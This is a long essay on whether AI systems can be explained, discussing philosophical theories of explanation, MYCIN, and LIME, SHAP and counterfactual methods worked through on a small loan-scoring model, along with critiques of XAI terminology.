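# Can AI systems be explained? The philosophical dispute over explanation for technical artefacts

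## What is in dispute when people ask whether AI can be explained?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that aims to make AI systems, or individual outputs of them, understandable to people. The name also covers the field's methods. Banks, hospitals and public offices use programs that score loan applicants or read X-rays, and often nobody who works there can say how the program arrived at a given result. XAI researchers offer tools for such cases. Philosophers disagree about whether the outputs of these tools should be called explanations, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they disagree about what an explanation is.

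### Explanation and understanding

Many philosophers of science treat an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, adopts this as a working definition and gives the example of a window that shattered because someone threw a rock at it. What needs explaining, here the shattering, is the explanandum, and what explains it, here the throw, is the explanans. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim defined the two terms more strictly in 1948. They took both to consist of sentences and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* recounts, required the sentences of the explanans to be true. Philosophers call this condition factivity. It matters for AI because many XAI methods produce accounts that match the model only roughly.

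But a true description does not always explain. A bird guide can describe a species accurately without explaining to a biologist why the bird looks as it does. Similarly, a complete printout of a model's parameters may be entirely correct without explaining anything.

People also use "explain" in ways that have little to do with why things happen. They explain what a word means, how to bake a pie, or why they made a decision, where explaining amounts to defending it. The theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey were not meant to cover those uses. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, thinks the last use is the one that matters when a bank rejects a credit card application, because the customer who asks "why?" wants a justification, which a list of causes does not provide.

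Having an explanation is also different from understanding. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes a biology student who has learned by rote the formulas for "effective population", the adjusted population size that biologists put into a model to correct for its simplifications. The student picks the right formula, gets the right answer, and even knows the correct explanation of why certain gene variants die out, but has no idea why the calculation needs an adjusted number. For Strevens, understanding why something happens requires grasping a correct explanation, and this student grasps very little of the one they have. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) similarly distinguishes causes or reasons, which can exist without anyone knowing of them, from explanations, which depend on what somebody knows and on the context. On that view,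 a refused loan has causes but no explanation before anyone asks why it was refused.

### From written rules to fitted numbers

Researchers were building programs that could explain themselves long before people talked about XAI. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics, drew its conclusions from if-then rules that its builders had obtained from medical experts. Using Rule 009, for example, it concludes from a negative gram stain (a standard laboratory test) and a round shape that the organism is Neisseria, with a certainty of 0.8. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the doctor does this after the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN responds by printing Rule 037, showing the three premises already settled,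 the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow. The doctor could also type HOW with the number of a premise to see the rule behind it or, if the doctor had supplied the fact, the words "You said so".

MYCIN recorded every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for that goal, and whether each rule succeeded. It translated rules into English by filling in templates for the 60 building blocks that made up the rules. The rule shown on the doctor's screen could pass for an explanation because it was the same rule that had produced the conclusion.

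Even so, the explanations were limited. William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to reuse its rules in a program for teaching medical students and was surprised by how little the explanation facility could help them. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in developing bone and blackens the permanent teeth. The rule includes neither fact, so MYCIN could print it but couldn't explain why a doctor should follow it. MYCIN also often asked one question before another for no reason except that someone had entered one rule before another.

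Kim, in *Unexplainable Explainable AI* (2023), holds that nobody has reason to demand an explanation from a rule-based program, since explainability is its intrinsic principle. That seems right for tracing which premise led to which conclusion, but it seems wrong for the tetracycline rule, where even a complete trace doesn't explain why the rule holds.

A trained model contains no list of rules that someone could print out. In supervised learning, the set-up that Räz describes, developers collect examples that pair an input with its correct output, and they choose a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. An optimisation procedure changes the parameters to shrink the gap between the formula's outputs and the correct ones. The developers then test the result on examples they held back, to see whether it also works on new cases. People choose the data, the formula and the procedure,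 but nobody writes down the rule that leads from an input to an output. Kim observes that people once used the word "explainable" to advertise a strength of AI programs and now use it to express a demand that the programs fail to meet.

### A loan model small enough to work by hand

Suppose a lender has a model that takes an applicant's income, x1, and debt, x2, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes two intermediate quantities and then a score:

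h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

score = 2·h1 − h2

The lender approves at a score of 0.5 or more. Suppose also that an optimisation procedure set the numbers in these formulas by fitting them to records of past loans. The quantity h1 is the amount by which income exceeds debt, or zero if debt is larger. The quantity h2 is zero until the sum of income and debt exceeds 1, and above that it lowers the score.

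An applicant has an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5. Then h1 and h2 are both 0.1, so the score is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the lender refuses.

Large models in current use have billions of parameters, while the loan model has eight: four weights on the inputs, two constants and two weights in the score. It is therefore useful for testing arguments that apply to models of any size, such as the claim that no fitted formula can have reasons. It is not a counterexample to the claim that AI defies explanation because of its size, but it helps to show whether the argument for that claim really depends on size.

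It also shows that there are many explananda. The formulas and the two inputs answer "Why did this applicant score 0.1?", but answering "Why does h2 count against anybody?" requires the loan records and the fitting procedure. Räz sorts explanations this way, by which part of machine learning needs explaining and which part does the explaining. The refused applicant may be asking a narrower question, such as why the result was refusal rather than approval, or which similar applications would have passed. Räz thinks some people are wrong to infer that applicants have no use for a model's inner workings, because the explanandum may be the refusal alone while the explanans has to come from inside the model.

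Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, warn that authors confuse explaining a model with using a model to explain the world. A classifier for skin lesions might teach dermatologists something about moles, but that is different from explaining how the classifier sorts its images, which is mostly what XAI research aims to do.

### Opacity, and to whom

Researchers call a system opaque to a person who cannot follow its workings, so the same system can be opaque to a customer and clear to an engineer. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or state may keep the system secret, the person may lack the technical skill to read it, or the opacity may come from how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates. Disclosure addresses secrecy, teaching addresses lack of skill, and XAI methods address the opacity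 that remains when an expert has full access.

Müller classifies opacity by who does not know how the system reached its output. Under shallow opacity, the customer does not know, though the bank could find out. Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either. Müller adds deep opacity, which no expert could remove even with the best efforts.

If the lender publishes the loan model, most of this disappears, because anyone who knows school algebra can follow the calculation. But an analyst who can compute h2 for every applicant may still have no idea what it represents. It might track people who earn well and borrow recklessly, or it might reflect an accident of the loan records. The philosopher Florian Boge treats these as two kinds of opacity, one about how a model works and one about what it has learned. Gim argues in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*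 (2026) that many existing XAI methods make the computation more visible but leave what the model has learned largely unresolved. The same gap appears in the loan model, which has only eight parameters, so the problem does not seem to be only one of scale.

### Three questions under one name

A lender's software might send an applicant a letter saying that the loan application failed because their debt was too high for their income. People who call this explainable AI may have any of three questions in mind.

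1. Can the system be the object of an explanation? That is, can anyone give a true and explanatory account of why the score was 0.1?
2. Does the system have reasons that an explanation could state? A loan officer might refuse in the light of the debt, taking it to count against the loan. Did the model do anything of the kind?
3. Can the system be the one who explains? The letter came out of a program, but it is a further matter whether the program explained anything to anybody.

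The loan model looks easy to explain, given the arithmetic above. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reports an argument that the same is true of deep neural networks, which are models with many layers of such intermediate quantities. On this argument, the network's configuration is the lawlike connection, the input is the particular circumstance, and the output follows from them. Andrés Páez concludes the opposite. As Knoks and Raleigh summarise the argument, explanations must be true, but XAI's simplified accounts of a network are only coarse approximations, so such systems have no explanations in the traditional sense. Páez nonetheless allows that people can understand them, much as an engineer understands a collapsed bridge through Newtonian physics, which is strictly speaking false. This is the reverse of the case of Strevens's student, who had the explanation but lacked the understanding.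 A reader could consistently accept both arguments about networks, because the first takes the entire network as the explanans and the second takes a simplified stand-in.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that causal explanations suit the outputs of XAI methods, but that a reason explanation, which accounts for an action by the considerations in light of which the agent acted, does not fit a black-box model. Zerilli takes the opposing side in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, starting from the observation that people ordinarily give reasons for decisions, even official and high-stakes ones, in the everyday vocabulary of beliefs and desires. Baum, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) start from responsibility. They argue that a person who acts on a system's recommendation can answer for the decision only with an explanation of that recommendation,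 and they think reason explanations serve this purpose especially well. This argument concerns what the person needs and does not by itself establish that the system has reasons. They say that whether such explanations fit AI systems needs examining.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, define the explaining system separately from the system being explained, since the two are easily confused but need not be the same. For example, a smart-home app can tell its user what the coffee machine is doing. Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, goes further and separates explaining from disclosing inner workings. People explain their actions to one another without revealing what their neurons did, and Esposito asks no more of machines, whose explanations may differ from the processes that produced the output. For those who hold that an explanation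 must be true (factivity), this leaves open how far the two may differ.

Müller, by contrast, does not expect an AI to explain its reasoning, which would take more moral autonomy than people now attribute to such systems. Müller wants the human users to be able to explain the decisions they based on it. MYCIN fits this division of labour quite well. Its conclusions could be traced and it printed answers to questions, but the reasons in its rules came from the physicians. Clancey later wrote that the listing once labelled "What Mycin Knows" should have read "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

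If a model has reasons for its outputs, then stating those reasons explains the outputs, so the system can be explained. The reverse does not hold, as Graff's position shows. Whether a machine that explains must also have reasons depends on what explaining takes. In *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) build software on the theory that explaining is an illocutionary act, something a speaker does in saying something, such as promising or warning. On their account, explaining differs from merely answering a question because it involves a deliberate intent to produce understanding. With the lender's letter, that intent could belong to the program or to the person who designed it to write such letters.

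## What do the methods called explainable AI compute?

A lender who wants to send refused applicants an automatic letter about their debt and income could use any of three well-known methods to produce its content. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around the applicant's case, SHAP divides the score among the inputs, and a counterfactual explanation describes a similar application that would have passed. All three are post-hoc methods, meaning that they work on a finished model. An analyst can use them by running the model on many inputs, without seeing its formulas. Because the loan model's formulas are visible, we can check what each method gets right about it.

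### LIME: a straight line around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME produces a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that only has to approximate a complex one near a single case.

Suppose the complex model sorts newsgroup posts by topic. LIME first describes a post in terms a reader can follow, such as which words it contains, even if the classifier works on something less readable. It makes many altered copies of the post by deleting words at random, runs the classifier on each copy and records the output. Then it fits a linear formula to these records, with one weight per word, by minimising

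sum over all copies of: closeness to the original × (classifier's output − formula's output)²

Errors on near copies therefore count more than errors on distant ones. The user also limits how many words can have a weight, to keep the result short.

So the output is the short weighted sum of words that best imitates the classifier on posts much like this one. This can be very useful. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. For one post, the words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone who had seen only the accuracy figure would probably have trusted this classifier.

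For numerical inputs, the altered copies are applications with slightly different numbers. The refused applicant has an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5. As long as neither figure moves by more than 0.05, h1 and h2 both stay above zero or just reach it, and the loan model reduces to

score = 2·(income − debt) − (income + debt − 1) = 1 + income − 3·debt

With a narrow enough neighbourhood, LIME would recover this formula almost exactly, and the formula is true there. An extra 0.01 of debt lowers the score by 0.03 points, and an extra 0.01 of income raises it by 0.01.

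This formula can mislead an applicant who acts on it. It predicts that cutting debt to 0.366 would give a score of 0.502, enough for approval, but the loan model gives that application 0.468 and refuses it again. The scores differ because h2 reaches zero before debt falls to 0.366, and each further cut in debt then raises the score by only two thirds as much as before.

A wider neighbourhood doesn't fix this. If the analyst spreads the sample evenly over the whole scale and counts every case equally, the best-fitting line is about 0.67 + 0.5·income − 1.5·debt. Both weights have halved, and the line gives the applicant 0.22 instead of 0.1. The analyst has to choose how wide to make the neighbourhood, and nothing in the loan model determines that choice.

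Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge such limits. If a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear formula. The chosen vocabulary also can't express some behaviour. For example, a list of image patches can't show that a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The researchers suggest reporting the formula together with how well it fits the sampled cases. Whether a slightly false stand-in can still explain anything is a separate dispute.

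### SHAP: dividing the score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in an output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method of attribution, SHAP, from a problem in game theory. Several players earn a sum together, and someone has to divide it fairly. Lloyd Shapley's solution was to let the players join one at a time, note how much the total changes when each one joins, and average this over all possible orders of joining. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the sum. With n inputs, the share of input i is

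φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the output has three properties they consider desirable. The shares must add up to the difference between the output and a base value. An absent input must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share must not fall. LIME's linear formulas belong to the same family, and LIME yields Shapley values under one particular weighting of the samples.

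The proof doesn't fix what "only income is known" means, however. The loan model can't run without a debt figure, so something has to fill the gap. Lundberg and Lee use the average output over the data, given the known inputs. A simpler option is to borrow the missing figures from a single comparison case, which researchers call a baseline. One candidate is an approved applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.2, for whom h1 is 0.6, h2 is 0 and the score is 1.2. Another common choice is to set missing inputs to zero. The loan model then gives these scores:

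| Inputs taken from the refused applicant | Rest from the approved applicant | Rest set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.2 | 0 |
| income only | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| debt only | 0.3 | 0 |
| both | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With two inputs there are two joining orders, so every fraction in the formula is ½. Against the approved applicant:

income: ½·[(0.8 − 1.2) + (0.1 − 0.3)] = −0.3

debt: ½·[(0.3 − 1.2) + (0.1 − 0.8)] = −0.8

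The shares add up to −1.1, which is the gap between 0.1 and 1.2. Against the zero baseline:

income: ½·[(1.2 − 0) + (0.1 − 0)] = +0.65

debt: ½·[(0 − 0) + (0.1 − 1.2)] = −0.55

These add up to 0.1, again as they should. But income's share has changed sign and is now larger than debt's.

Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. The values −0.3 and −0.8 answer "Why did this applicant score 0.1 rather than the other applicant's 1.2?", and income counts against the applicant because the other one earned more. The values +0.65 and −0.55 answer "Why did this applicant score 0.1 rather than the 0 of somebody with no income and no debt?", and income counts in the applicant's favour because 0.6 is better than none. Philosophers call questions of the form "why this rather than that?" contrastive. An attribution answers a contrastive question, so someone must choose the contrast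 before computing it.

A refused applicant presumably wants to know why the lender did not approve the loan, so the zero baseline looks like a poor choice for the letter. But more than one baseline fits the question of why the loan was refused rather than approved. One is an applicant with an income of 0.7 and a debt of 0.4, who scores exactly 0.5 and just passes. Against that baseline, the shares are −0.1 for income and −0.3 for debt. Averaging over the lender's records is not clearly more neutral, because it replaces a particular approved applicant with a typical one, and who is typical depends on who has applied.

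### Counterfactual explanation: the nearest application that would have passed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed leaving the model's inner workings aside and telling people what would have had to be different. Their example is a person who was refused a loan with an annual income of £30,000 and would have received an offer with £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

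λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the desired score and d measures how far x′ is from the real input x. The program raises λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′.

Suppose only one of the loan applicant's inputs may change. If income stays at 0.6, debt has to fall to 0.35, which makes h1 0.25, h2 zero and the score 0.5. If debt stays at 0.5, income has to rise to 1.0, the top of the scale, which makes h1 and h2 both 0.5 and the score 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Unlike the advice from the local formula, these numbers are exact, because the search ends by running the model on the altered application.

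The output is the smallest change that would have led to approval. A person must again make a choice, this time about how to measure the size of a change. If distance is the plain sum of the changes to income and debt, no approved application is nearer than the one with debt cut to 0.35. With straight-line distance, the nearest approved application changes both inputs a little, to an income of 0.64 and a debt of 0.38. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by how much that input typically varies from person to person. If this variation were 0.2 for incomes and 0.05 for debts, the nearest approved application would be the one with an income of 1.0.

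The same thing happens with real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then searched for changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For one Black student, using straight-line distance produced a counterfactual in which the student was white, the earlier grade average rose from 3.3 to 5.3 and the exam score hardly changed. With their recommended distance, the grade average stayed at 3.3, the exam score rose from 28 to 33.5 and the student was again white.

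That result is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But as they point out, a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, since it describes only some of the dependencies. A lender can therefore choose which dependencies to disclose. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe a lender that tells an applicant to earn more, stay longer in a job and borrow less, while withholding the equally true statement that she would have been approved if she were a man. Wachter and colleagues think several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than the single nearest one. Providing several makes this kind of selection harder but doesn't prevent it.

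### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost none of them minded differences in the raw numbers, but they cared whether the methods agreed on which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign.

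Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which are the slopes of the output with respect to each input. The data covered defendants in the United States, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some individuals. Disagreement was stronger on the German credit data, possibly because there were 20 inputs instead of 7. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels.

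They then showed 25 people pairs of conflicting attributions and asked which they would rely on. Participants often chose a method for reasons unrelated to the case in front of them, such as the theory behind it or how recently its paper had come out. Others picked whatever matched their intuition. Of the 14 people who reported meeting such disagreements in their own work, 86% resolved them by arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. With so few people, that figure is suggestive at best.

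The two SHAP calculations for the loan applicant are both correct, yet they disagree badly by these measures. They rank the inputs in opposite orders, so the rank correlation is −1, and they agree on the sign of only one of the two inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues on similar grounds that disagreement is informative only when the methods share such choices as the baseline and the way of handling missing inputs. Comparing a plain gradient with SHAP, as Krishna and colleagues did, fails this condition because the two compute different quantities.

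This seems right, and it makes the findings much less puzzling. It offers less reassurance to anyone who has to write the letter, because the choices remain and the software's default settings determine them. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies a model that detects floods in radar images and examines how the choice of alteration changes the attributions within a single method. It also warns against taking agreement between methods as proof, since they can agree and all be wrong.

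*GRANITE* (2026) takes a more constructive approach and looks for regions of the input space where different attributions agree. The loan model has such a region where h1 and h2 are both positive, because its formula is linear there. The refused applicant and the barely approved one, with an income of 0.7 and a debt of 0.4, both lie in this region. SHAP's values of −0.1 and −0.3 are therefore the local weights, 1 and −3, multiplied by the differences in income and debt between the two applicants. *GRANITE* traces disagreement to interaction between inputs, which makes the loan model nonlinear outside this region, and to correlation between inputs. For example, an analyst who fills in a missing debt figure can average over everybody or only over people with a similar income, and the two averages differ when income and debt are correlated.

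### What nobody can infer from an attribution alone

A positive share for income doesn't reliably show that more income would help, although applicants will naturally read an attribution as advice of this kind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that in general this inference can be no better than guessing.

The loan model contains a counterexample. An applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.8 scores −0.3, and income has a share of +0.35 against the zero baseline. But if this applicant's income rises to 0.6, the score drops to −0.4, because h1 stays at zero while h2 grows.

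It's also easy to build a second model that has the same attribution as the first but responds to a higher income in the opposite way. For the original applicant and the zero baseline, SHAP runs the model only at incomes of 0 and 0.6. Subtracting 5·income·(income − 0.6) from the loan score leaves it unchanged at both incomes, so the shares stay at +0.65 and −0.55 and can't be used to tell the two models apart. But if the applicant's income goes up to 0.7, the original score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, while the altered model's score falls from 0.1 to −0.15.

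The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A complete method's shares add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. A linear method, when a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, gives each input the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a straight path from the baseline to the case. The theorem makes two assumptions:

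- The input can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in either of the suspected ways near the case and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size, built from units like h1 and h2, satisfy this. Linear models don't, and for them the inference is safe.

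Suppose a user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that more income raises the score or that it lowers it. The user may follow any rule that looks only at the attribution. The rule guarantees one success rate when the first hypothesis is true and another when the second is true. Under the two assumptions, these rates add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin flip. The proof works much like the altered loan model. Completeness ties the shares to the model's behaviour far away, at the baseline, so changing the model there can produce any share without changing its behaviour near the case.

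A guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, and attributions might be more reliable on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a very simple family of one-input formulas with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images, and compared the attributions with how the networks responded when an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but none of the methods beat random guessing on images.

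Under the theorem, the loan applicant's attributions of −0.3 and −0.8 still correctly divide the gap to the approved applicant, but predictions about changes do not follow from those shares. People do make such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's overall result. The theorem would apply even if every complete and linear method gave identical numbers, so it is not about disagreement between methods, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it as showing that such disagreement is no accident of any particular method.

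The proposed remedy is to answer the question directly by running the model on altered inputs. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change to the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A counterfactual search similarly tests altered inputs to answer one question, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

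Later results show further limits. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions that give every input its own number can fail on a single group of correlated inputs, even when the function is very simple. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when some inputs carry nearly the same information. If the lender records both yearly and monthly income, two training runs may produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on the yearly figure and the other on the monthly one. A ranking that is faithful to each model then changes from one run to the next, and the only way to keep it stable is to leave the two inputs unranked.

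*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model that make the same predictions, and finds that the attributions still differ. So the explanation a loan applicant gets for a refusal could depend on which type of model the lender's developers preferred, even if either type would have refused the loan.

### Do counterfactuals identify causes?

The philosopher Sam Baron raises a different objection in an article for The Conversation. He describes a bank that refuses a woman called Sara a loan because an AI system gave her a low credit score. The bank feeds the system altered versions of her data and finds that the smallest change that would have got her the loan is a higher income, so it tells her that her income was too low. Baron thinks this may be a mistake, because varying inputs and watching outputs reveals only correlations, while explaining an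 event requires knowing what caused it. The bank can tell Sara that income and credit score are correlated, but that doesn't explain its decision.

This seems too strong as a claim about the program. The bank ran an experiment when it entered a different income and left every other field unchanged. If it had instead looked through old files and noticed that people with low incomes tended to get low scores, it would have found a correlation. Wachter and colleagues compare their approach to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which one sets a single variable and sees what follows. On that kind of account, the bank has fairly good evidence that the income entered on the form affects the score.

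Baron's conclusion that counterfactual information needs supplementing holds up better than the argument about correlation. One reason is that explaining a model differs from explaining the world, as Knoks and Raleigh point out. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their statements describe only what a system "believes". Martens and colleagues note that an applicant may want to know why they are not creditworthy. A counterfactual, however, bears only on why the system denied them credit. The method also treats inputs as independent, but a person who takes a better-paid job may have to borrow for a car to get there.

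Even a counterfactual that is true of the program can mislead. The loan applicant would have passed with an income of 1.0, so a letter could give low income as the reason for the refusal. This suggests that the applicant's income was below a required minimum, but the loan model has no minimum that the applicant failed to meet. Someone with half the applicant's income (0.3) and a debt of 0.05 scores 0.5 and gets the loan.

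Counterfactuals can also miss causes altogether. An applicant with an income of 0.2 and a debt of 0.9 scores −0.1. Without any debt, the score would be 0.4, which still means refusal. With the highest possible income and the same debt, it would be −0.7. Changing one input alone never leads to approval, so a search restricted to such changes finds nothing, though it would be odd to conclude that neither income nor debt had anything to do with the refusal. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination, where either of two factors would have been enough on its own. A search that can change both inputs finds approved applications, but these don't show that either factor alone would have been enough for refusal. Showing that requires testing the inputs separately as well as together.

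### Is there only one question that these algorithms answer?

In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) argue that XAI algorithms serve a much more modest function than their name suggests. They imagine Alice, whose spam filter has flagged an email, and list seven questions she might ask, including why the filter flagged this email, how it distinguishes spam from other mail, how it works, why its verdict differs from hers, and what actually distinguishes spam from normal email.

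Renftle and colleagues then eliminate almost all of the questions. XAI algorithms describe models, so they can't settle what spam is. The algorithms also leave out how developers built the filter, and the researchers think a complete answer to "Why did it flag this email?" or "How does it work?" must include the training data and the choice of model type. Questions that compare the filter with another filter or with Alice's own judgement have a trivial answer, because complex models hardly ever work the same way as anything else. The remaining question is how the filter distinguishes spam from other mail. Its general form is how to represent a trained model as a simple function of interpreted attributes, which are properties that people can name and discuss.

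Answering this question involves approximation, which replaces a complex function with a simpler one, and translation, which connects the quantities a model uses to terms people understand. For example, a filter might rely on a computed quantity that happens to track the word "money", and nobody would know until they investigated.

This describes LIME very well, and SHAP too. SHAP's values for the loan applicant amount to the formula 1.2 − 0.3·a − 0.8·b, where a is 1 if the income is the refused applicant's and 0 if it is the approved applicant's, and b does the same for debt. The formula is a simple function of things people can name, but it only approximates the model. It gives the right score for both applicants, but for the two mixtures it gives 0.9 and 0.4, where the model gives 0.8 and 0.3.

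In the newsgroup example, too, LIME supplied the weights of words like "Posting", but people had to look through the training data to find out why such a word would matter. Renftle and colleagues think no algorithm supplies that part of the answer.

The argument works less well for counterfactuals. "Your loan would have been approved with a debt of 0.35" doesn't represent the model as a function or approximate anything. Renftle and colleagues mention that "Why did it flag this email?" could be read as a request for a small change that would have altered the verdict. They later drop the question because they take it to be about how the filter came to exist, but counterfactual methods do answer it on the first reading. So XAI algorithms seem to answer at least two questions, one about the model's behaviour over a range of cases and one about what would have changed a particular result. Their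 formulation also leaves out the contrast. The loan model has several simple stand-ins, each with different weights, and asking for "a simple function" doesn't determine which one the applicant should get.

Their analysis helps most with translation, which they say has received less attention than approximation. LIME, SHAP and the counterfactual search all describe the loan model in terms of income and debt, and h2 appears in none of their outputs. Yet h2 is why the local formula was a bad guide to cutting debt, and why a higher income would have lowered one applicant's score. Running the model on more applications won't show what h2 stands for among real borrowers.

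## Does "explanation" have one meaning in AI research?

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.5 and then sends an explanation. It might be SHAP's shares (−0.3 for income and −0.8 for debt), the formula that LIME fits around the case, a list of similar applicants whom the lender refused, a chart of how the score changes with debt, or a paragraph about the decision written by a language model. XAI researchers call all of these explanations, and the applicant will probably take any of them as an answer to "Why did you refuse me?"

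Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" Is Not a Technical Term*, consider this ambiguity a bigger problem for the field than the technical difficulties. They call "explanation" a suitcase word, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word with several meanings that people interpret differently depending on context. They say researchers switch between the technical and everyday senses when they promote their work, and that the field therefore produces explanations that meet some technical definition but aren't the ones people need. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, while the passenger may need to hear that it was trying to save a life. A court wants to know who is responsible for the damage, which neither of the other explanations settles.

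Readers may not notice when they get the wrong kind of explanation. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people are satisfied with empty information if it is phrased as an explanation. For example, "We refused your application because it did not meet our approval criteria" is phrased as an explanation but leaves out which criteria the applicant failed to meet.

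Specialists don't agree on the vocabulary either. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) asked 15 people in industry and academia about "explainability" and "interpretability", and seven thought the words were interchangeable. *XAI Handbook* (2021) asks whether an explanation is an action, an outcome, a process or an object. It first defines explanation as "the process of describing one or more facts", which would include the bird guide that describes a species without explaining anything, but then adds that the purpose is human understanding. *Position* (2026) still finds no consensus and asks whether any type of information at all could qualify as an explanation.

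### Did DARPA weaken its own definition?

Kim is harsher, accusing XAI, a programme funded by the US military research agency DARPA, of a "surreptitious definitional retreat". For Kim, explaining a deep network would mean showing why each internal pattern has the number it has, how the function changed during training, and how the input causes what happens in each hidden layer. XAI aimed instead at systems that call a picture a cat and add that it has cat-like ears and whiskers. Kim compares this to tagging a wild animal and measuring it again years later. The researchers can tell that it is the same animal and how much it has grown, but not where it ate or what it did.

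Kim thinks the programme's use of the word has the form of a fallacy that Immanuel Kant found in the metaphysics of his time. The metaphysicians argued that every absolute subject is a substance, that the "I" is the absolute subject of its judgements, and that the "I" is therefore a substance. Kant objected that "subject" refers to a logical role in one premise and to a real thing in the other. The matching argument about XAI would be:

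1. An explanation of a decision shows how the decision came about.
2. XAI systems produce explanations of their decisions.
3. So XAI systems show how their decisions came about.

The first premise is true if "explanation" means causal explanation. The second is true only if labels such as "cat-like ears" count as explanations, and in that sense of the word the first premise is false.

Kim seems right about the fallacy, but the evidence for a retreat is weaker. DARPA's definition, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) quotes it, refers to techniques that let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. It is openly about users and doesn't mention a network's internal workings. Kim takes the stricter standard from earlier AI research and Hempel's tradition in philosophy, so DARPA departed from other people's definition, not its own.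 It's also hard to call the departure surreptitious when DARPA, as Kim reports, rated deep learning the least explainable technique and called measuring the effects of explanations an open research question.

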